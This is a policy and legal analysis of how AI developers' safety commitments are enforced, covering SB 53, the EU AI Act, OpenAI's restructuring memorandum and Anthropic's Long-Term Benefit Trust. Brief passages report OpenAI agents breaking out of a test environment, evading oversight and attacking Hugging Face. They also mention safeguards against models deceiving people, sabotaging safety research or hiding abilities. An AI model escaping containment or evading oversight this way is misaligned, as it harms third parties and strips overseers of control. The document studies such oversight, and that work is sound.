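Every American state has a similar law against deceptive practices, and state attorneys general can use it without waiting for the FTC. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The trade publication PPC Land reports that the complaint contrasts OpenAI's public statements about safety with harms to users. The Florida Attorney General brought the case in the public interest and named both OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its public benefit corporation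 as defendants. The case is not mainly about a safety framework, but if the state wins, a court will have treated general statements about safety as enforceable representations.

California once allowed private campaigners to bring such cases. Marc Kasky sued Nike in 1998 over its public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories, although he had suffered no loss. The state's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2002, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. In 2004, voters restricted private suits under the state's unfair-competition law to people who had lost money or property.

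A customer can still meet that test. In *Kwikset* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label could sue, since they would not otherwise have bought them. A business that paid for a model because its developer promised an audit could make the same argument, but a campaigner who had bought nothing could not.

#### Investors

Investors in public or private companies can sue under federal securities law if the company deliberately or recklessly misled them on an important point and they lost money as a result. In a public offering, buyers can sue over material errors in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. That rule may soon matter for AI developers, since Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the securities regulator.

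The usual defence is "puffery", meaning the statement was too vague or optimistic for a reasonable investor to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's investors sued after its chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's ethics code. A federal appeal court rejected the claim in 2017 because such codes are "inherently aspirational".

The puffery defence is weaker when a company gives figures or describes its practices. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy mine killed 29 workers, and investors argued that the company had misled them about its safety record. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. By analogy, an AI developer could probably defend "we take safety seriously" as puffery, but not "an outside auditor tested this model before training".

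But investors sue for their own losses, and a court would not order the missing audit. If skipping the audit raises the share price, they have no losses to claim.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly solves this problem by making the framework enforceable. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

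A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The company must review the framework every year and, with each new frontier model, publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

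The act separately forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have the duty, though penalties for several violations could add up.

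The act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees who are punished for this can sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Suppose the company in the running example has put its audit into its California framework. If it skips the audit in 2032 without changing the framework, it breaks the law. But it could delete the audit clause, start training the next day, and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. The Attorney General could sue if the published reasons were misleading, but apparently not if they were merely weak.

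#### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it and give the text to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the act still applies to both.

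Besides fining a company, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It is therefore the only enforcer described here that could keep a dangerous model from customers because a developer's precautions were inadequate.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach, and Illinois's SB 315 is another state law on frontier developers. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

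| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | European Commission | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

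The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. No fine over a developer's safety framework is known yet under any of these laws, so for now their effect depends on what companies expect the enforcers to do. The statutes may also change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override those laws.

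### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the act took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the company had promised in its Preparedness Framework not to release a model rated "high" risk before safeguards were in place. Altman announced that this was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and was treating it as if it had.

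The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as measures to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

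The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already outscored all others on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI published its reading of the rule, and that reading may be right. But a company that explains an ambiguous rule on the day it applies it has an interest in how the rule is read. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but no court has decided whether the same approach applies to a safety framework. The act's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it does not excuse a failure to comply.

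The Midas Project could publicise its complaint but not take it to court under SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the office does nothing, nobody else can ask a judge to decide under SB 53 whether OpenAI followed its framework.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as the company's framework under California law. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU's code requires. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements.

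Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one. The table lists the main differences, including one the campaign does not mention.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
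| The most dangerous models | Stop further development when a model reaches "critical" capability in certain fields | Do not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input |
| Models used inside the company | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |

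OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is weaker than its *Preparedness Framework* on stopping development and on outside testing. But the new framework sets a much lower bar for what counts as severe harm. An attack that killed 200 people would be well within its scope but far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI describes its methods for that risk as exploratory.

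The treatment of internal models became important within two months, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Some of the models involved were not available to customers. The new framework may still have covered the incident because the agents evaded oversight, but the Attorney General would have to establish that the framework applied before asking whether OpenAI had followed it.

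OpenAI still uses the older framework. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the company paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached critical capability in cybersecurity. But the campaign also found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. It further found that OpenAI had not written the safeguards for critical models when it designated Astra as critical, though the company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

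### Does legal liability make companies promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety framework has a reason to promise less in it, and the easiest way to comply with SB 53 is to adopt a modest plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as little more than adopting a plan of one's choice and being honest about it.

OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation. It put its more cautious wording in the document that California can enforce and left the promise to stop development in the document it calls its own approach. The new framework appeared less than four months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. The EU's enforcement powers were also about to begin, so the dates do not show which prompted the framework.

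Anthropic also covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It says in the Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles differing legal requirements elsewhere to keep the policy focused on the most serious risks. The separate document already gave Anthropic a way to limit its liability under SB 53 without changing its pledge, so avoiding liability probably wasn't why it dropped the pledge in version 3.0, eight weeks after the law took effect. Its published reasons concern competition, politics and the difficulty of measuring risk.

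Companies also weakened their promises before any of these laws applied to them. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. In May, the same month it brought its next security standard into use, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to withstand. Liability under SB 53 cannot explain either change.

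The law has also added promises. OpenAI now has to publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days and manage risks far smaller than those in its voluntary framework. The evidence so far therefore suggests more clearly that liability affects where companies put their strongest promises than that it reduces what they promise overall. A better test would compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold before and after 2026, but few companies are close to it.

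A frontier developer that moves a promise to a voluntary document still faces some legal risk, because SB 53's rule against misleading statements applies to anything it says about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI kept advertising that it would stop developing critical models but secretly continued developing them, the Attorney General could sue without relying on the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI could avoid such a suit by openly withdrawing the promise, as Anthropic did.

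Lawmakers can weaken developers' incentive to promise less by setting minimum precautions themselves. The EU comes closer to this than California, because EU law requires providers to reduce systemic risks even if they promise very little in their own frameworks.

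## Who holds OpenAI's safety commitments?

OpenAI can rewrite its safety frameworks alone, but it needs a public official's signature to withdraw some of its other promises. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with California's attorney general so that the state would not oppose a restructuring of the company. Under that agreement, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a model's release. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business.

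### A charity that owned a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) observes that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, but the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have a legal duty to do so. Delaware's attorney general can enforce that duty on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies as "all of humanity".

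In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computers and staff. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to think of their investment as like a donation.

### November 2023

By late 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chair, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman from the board. They had the legal power to do both, and investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had reportedly committed about $13 billion.

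Altman was set to return within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any staff who followed them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors gave staff little explanation for the dismissal. If they had refused to reinstate Altman, the nonprofit might have controlled a company with almost no employees, while its former staff continued the work at Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board as part of the settlement.

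A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode was therefore a poor test of any particular safety commitment, but it showed how much the board's power depended on people who had no vote. A director who wants to halt a popular model could face the same threat of mass resignation today, and nothing in the 2025 agreement addresses that threat.

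### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would instead fund work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated the proposal. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October.

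According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, but lost its day-to-day management of the business, its right to profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

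The campaign still judged the result much better than the original proposal, mainly because of the concessions the attorneys general obtained. The concessions to California are in a 28-clause memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October.

### The nonprofit's special share

Clause 2 concerns the Class N common stock, a special class of shares that the nonprofit holds. As long as the nonprofit holds these shares, it alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.

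Other stockholders have limited power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining votes. Investors could therefore remove a director they considered too cautious, but the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

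Under clause 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for Class B stock, for example in an acquisition
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

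The last item covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", similar to the wording that entitled the preferred stockholders to a vote in *Avatex*. A buyer would find it hard to use a merger to get around the special share.

But the nonprofit keeps these approval rights, and its power to appoint directors, only while it holds the Class N stock, and under clause 2 its own board decides whether to give up that stock. The memorandum sets no price or conditions for doing so. The nonprofit's board would still have to justify the decision under its duty to the mission, and an attorney general could challenge it in court.

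### Decisions about safety

A PBC's directors normally balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. Under clause 8, the PBC's certificate must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest".

This rule strongly protects a director who already wants to be careful, because no stockholder can complain that she ignored the cost. It does less to restrain a director who sincerely believes that a quick release will help humanity, because she can vote for it without thinking about money.

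The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define except to include everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee does. A decision to release a model that could help someone design a virus plainly qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law may not. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying. Clause 7 also does not name the rule among the things that the PBC needs permission to change, although the nonprofit appoints the board that would have to propose repealing the rule.

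#### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Under clause 9, a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Clause 11 lets the committee require precautions, up to and including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, so the committee can be stricter than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

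The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring. Clause 10 lets the chair attend all PBC board and committee meetings and receive the information the PBC's directors regularly get.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. Clause 11 mentions only releases, but a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Clause 9 covers the "development" of models as well as their deployment. The answer is probably in the contract and in a September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers. OpenAI has not published either document, according to Not For Private Gain.

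### What California can insist on

The attorney general is a party to the memorandum and can monitor OpenAI in several ways. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year (clause 17). The PBC's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year (clause 18).

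Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review the proposal. If OpenAI leaves out required information, the notice does not count as filed and the 21 days do not start.

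Notice does not give the attorney general a veto, so if OpenAI goes ahead despite an objection, the state has to ask a judge to intervene. Clause 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Under clause 27, the memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing, so neither a new OpenAI board nor a new attorney general can cancel it alone.

In return for OpenAI's commitments, the attorney general agreed in clause 22 not to object to the restructuring, provided that the company's information was complete and accurate. That exchange, the named court and the signatures make the memorandum look much more like a contract than AI developers' joint pledges do. Some of its terms, such as the 21 days, are also precise enough for a judge to apply. Others are too vague, such as OpenAI's promise in clause 12 to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which a very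 small measure might satisfy.

The memorandum sets no fine for a breach and gives nobody outside the two parties a right to sue. An employee who learns that the PBC has ignored the committee can tell the attorney general, but cannot enforce the memorandum herself.

### Delaware's statement of no objection

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same promises. Not For Private Gain lists 20 commitments in the California memorandum and matches 18 of them to paragraphs in Delaware's document. The other two are about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and the nonprofit's charitable assets in California.

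OpenAI's commitments to Delaware take a different legal form, as conditions of Jennings's statement that she did not object to the restructuring. If OpenAI broke them, she could also rely on the duties that the nonprofit's directors owe under Delaware law. Having two enforcers makes the arrangement safer, because if California released OpenAI from its commitments, OpenAI would still be bound by what it promised Delaware.

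Both states also required the PBC to adopt the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shares its values and is close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would bind the company legally only if OpenAI put it in the PBC's certificate, which OpenAI has not done. California's clause 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use, which leaves much open to interpretation.

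### How a later board could loosen the commitments

OpenAI's safety commitments sit in several documents, and different people can change each one.

| Commitment | Where OpenAI put it | How it could end or change |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors | Class N share | The nonprofit gives up the share, or consents to an amendment after 21 days' notice |
| The nonprofit approves changes to the mission | Class N share | As above |
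| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The PBC's certificate | The PBC amends its certificate |
| The committee approves safety decisions | Contract between the nonprofit and the PBC | The two amend it and promptly send California any material change |
| The committee can halt releases | Powers that the nonprofit's board granted | The nonprofit's board changes them, after telling California |
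| All of the above, as promises to California | Memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing |

Any of these changes might breach the memorandum or the directors' duties, but somebody would have to take OpenAI to court to establish that.

The easiest change, replacing the committee's members, may not require an amendment. Suppose that in 2032 the committee refuses to let the PBC release a model, and the delay costs $2 billion a month. The nonprofit's board normally decides who sits on its committees, so a majority could replace the members who refused. The memorandum requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. It named Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. His successor must be a nonprofit director who is not on the PBC's board, but need not know anything about AI safety.

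An attorney general who found out could argue that the directors had put money before the mission. The directors would answer that they had lost confidence in the committee's judgment. A court might struggle to tell which was true, and the model might already be on sale by then.

### Almost the same people on both boards

In September 2026 the nonprofit had eleven directors, and nine of them also sat on the PBC's board. Those nine are supposed to supervise the PBC on the public's behalf while also running it. If the PBC breaks its contract with the nonprofit, the nonprofit's directors would have to authorise a lawsuit in which most of them would be accused.

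OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit. A separate nonprofit board might know little about the business and learn of problems late, and separate boards could spend their time fighting, as Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's did. But the arrangement works only if the directors can put the mission first when the two boards' interests conflict. Clause 21 requires those who sit on both boards to take annual training on this from the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

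Clause 15 also requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies as independent. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY would join both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, adds that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Such ties make it harder to rely on the PBC's own judgment of independence, though they do not show that anyone made a bad decision.

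#### The second separate director

Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director, besides the committee's chair, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this deadline seven weeks early, on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

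California's text refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI's own page predicted that an existing director would move to the nonprofit's board alone, but Christiano was new. Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, and his appointment clearly satisfies that. *OpenAI Report Card*, though critical of OpenAI, accepts that the company met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Because OpenAI added a director and moved nobody, nine directors still sit on both boards.

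A company that wanted a quiet committee would probably not choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

### The first year

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had also led to delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, found it encouraging but could not tell when or why the committee had acted. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the delays may predate the memorandum.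 The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee never asked for anything very burdensome.

In September 2026 the campaign reviewed all 20 commitments. It rated five as compliant and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the independent majority. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign's lawyers did not allege any definite breach. That counts in OpenAI's favour, since they have opposed much of its restructuring, but they were working without the main contracts.

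Their most practical criticism is about staff. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked full time on supervising the PBC. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But clause 13 entitles the nonprofit to free help from the PBC's employees, and the nonprofit's board decides how much is reasonable if the two disagree, so its directors can get the committee more help if it is short of staff.

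OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This was the hardest test of this oversight so far, and the public still does not know what the committee was told beforehand or what it did.

The PBC's first annual report might answer that. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not published one, and later news coverage does not appear to mention one. Clause 17 requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date. If the year began when the restructuring closed, the first report was due by late October 2026, but OpenAI could argue that the reporting year is its financial year. The clause is easy to enforce because the attorney general can ask for the report at a quarterly meeting.

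### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. His main claims were that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He said he had given the money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public, and that the defendants had used it to build a business for private gain. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI denied making the promises he described. It said Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm and now wanted to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI.

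In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial. The trial took place in spring 2026 before an advisory jury, whose findings do not bind the judge. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He lost the case and appealed.

The jury's answer did not settle whether Musk, a donor and co-founder of the charity, had standing to sue. If his claims were late, they fail regardless of whether he had standing or OpenAI had breached a trust. If the appeal court disagrees about the deadline, it may have to rule on his standing or send the case back for another trial.

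The result shows that time limits can defeat private attempts to enforce a long-lived commitment. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary five years before Musk sued. If an organisation moves away from its purpose in small steps, a donor who waits until the change is obvious may find that the time limit for suing started with an early step. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is better suited to gradual change.

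Kolter and Taylor both testified about the nonprofit's oversight at the trial of Musk's suit, and most of what the public knows about how the committee has used its powers comes from Kolter's testimony.

### The attorneys general after the 2026 elections

The memorandum is with whoever holds the office of California attorney general. California and Delaware both held elections for attorney general on 3 November 2026, and voters re-elected the two people who had negotiated with OpenAI. Rob Bonta won again in California (Eslinger 2026, *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*), which has until 11 December to certify the results. Kathy Jennings won a third four-year term in Delaware (WHYY, *Kathy Jennings wins third term as Delaware attorney general*).

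Until early 2031, OpenAI will probably deal with officials who remember why each clause is there. California's term limits prevent Attorney General Bonta from running again in 2030, so the state will have a different attorney general by 2032. The successor will inherit the memorandum but may not care about it. If an attorney general neglects the quarterly meetings and never sues, OpenAI will be almost as free as if it had been formally released from the memorandum.

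Even an attorney general who wants to enforce the commitments has other work. Jennings's office has about 250 lawyers, who also prosecute every felony in Delaware and advise every state agency. Bonta filed his hundredth lawsuit against the Trump administration in October 2026, 21 months after Trump returned to office (IBTimes UK, *Filipino American Rob Bonta Wins California AG Race*, 2026). His office has still opened an investigation into the July attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

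California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. According to the memorandum's opening paragraphs, the company provides thousands of jobs and contributes more than a billion dollars a year to the state's economy. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its commitments on safety and charitable assets. A future attorney general might hesitate to sue a company that could move its jobs elsewhere, although under clause 19 the state would at least get three weeks' notice of a move.

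### What a stock-market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to go public (AP, 2026). It now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, and slow sales have increased the pressure to improve its finances before listing, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

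A listing would not by itself end the memorandum or the Class N rights. American stock exchanges allow companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. But underwriters or large investors might ask OpenAI to weaken the nonprofit's powers before they buy. The nonprofit would have to approve such a change and give California 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that the share's powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing, and the nonprofit to publish any approval it gives.

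If OpenAI listed its shares, outsiders could learn more than they can from the memorandum. The company would normally have to describe its governance in a prospectus and file its important contracts with the securities regulator, possibly including the contract with the Safety and Security Committee. Stockholders could also sue more easily over the PBC's duty to balance interests, since they would need shares worth only $2 million. Some would probably sue over too much caution, but the mission-only rule gives directors a good defence for decisions about safety.

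If the committee halted a major release, the share price might fall the same day, and employees and directors who own stock would see how much the decision had cost them. In November 2023, a planned sale of staff shares was one reason so many employees sided with Altman.

The nonprofit's shareholding would probably shrink too. OpenAI would sell new shares, and the nonprofit may sell some of its own to pay for the $25 billion it has promised to spend on health and on making society more resilient to AI. A smaller stake would make it less able to protect the directors it appoints. If the stake fell from 26% to 10%, the other stockholders could remove a PBC director with about 74% of their votes, down from 90%.

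## Who holds Anthropic's safety commitments?

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus is more guarded, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

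Nobody outside the company has a contract that would let them enforce Amodei's promise. Anthropic's more detailed commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can rewrite, so they depend heavily on who chooses the board. A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the company's seven co-founders control the votes that elect the other three.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

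Anthropic's first investors agreed in 2021 to a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later elect a director. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company spent two years looking for weaknesses in that design and replaced the committee with the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The most detailed description comes from Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers and so are not neutral.

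The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose is the same as the company's. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic pursues profit together with responsible AI development and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trustee who entirely ignored the stockholders' financial interests would therefore break the trust's terms.

Five voting trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, make the trust's decisions. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, mainly to keep the trust under that state's law and courts. Anthropic picked the first five voting trustees. Since then the serving trustees have chosen new ones, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, which Morley and colleagues present as accountability because the other trustees regularly reassess each member. Short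 terms also make a dissenter easy to remove, since the other trustees can decline to re-elect her without grounds for dismissal.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. It must also warn the trustees before certain major decisions. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the version in force in 2024 gave the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale of shares carrying half or more of the votes. By comparison, California gets 21 days' notice of a change of control at OpenAI.

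The trustees do not manage Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and can only replace directors until a majority of the board is willing to do it. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, adds that under the prospectus they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Their powers over Risk Reports are less secure than their power to elect directors, because those powers come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend.

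### Who can take the trustees to court

Morley and colleagues name two kinds of enforcer: the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They do not specify the size of the stake or how long it must be held.

The right to enforce the trust is more likely to protect profits than safety, unless some large stockholders care more about safety than about their returns. If the trustees elect four careless directors who approve a dangerous model, the company is unlikely to sue over a release it wanted, and the investors may have made money from it. If the trustees elect directors so cautious that sales collapse, both the company and the investors have a reason to sue, and they can argue that the trustees neglected the financial part of the trust's purpose.

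AI Lab Watch worried that stockholders could use this right to subvert the trust. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, its author wrote that an independent person had said such clauses were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He had not verified this.

The public is not among those named to enforce Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. By default, Delaware requires outsiders who go to court over a purpose trust to have a special interest, and fear of unsafe AI would probably not qualify.

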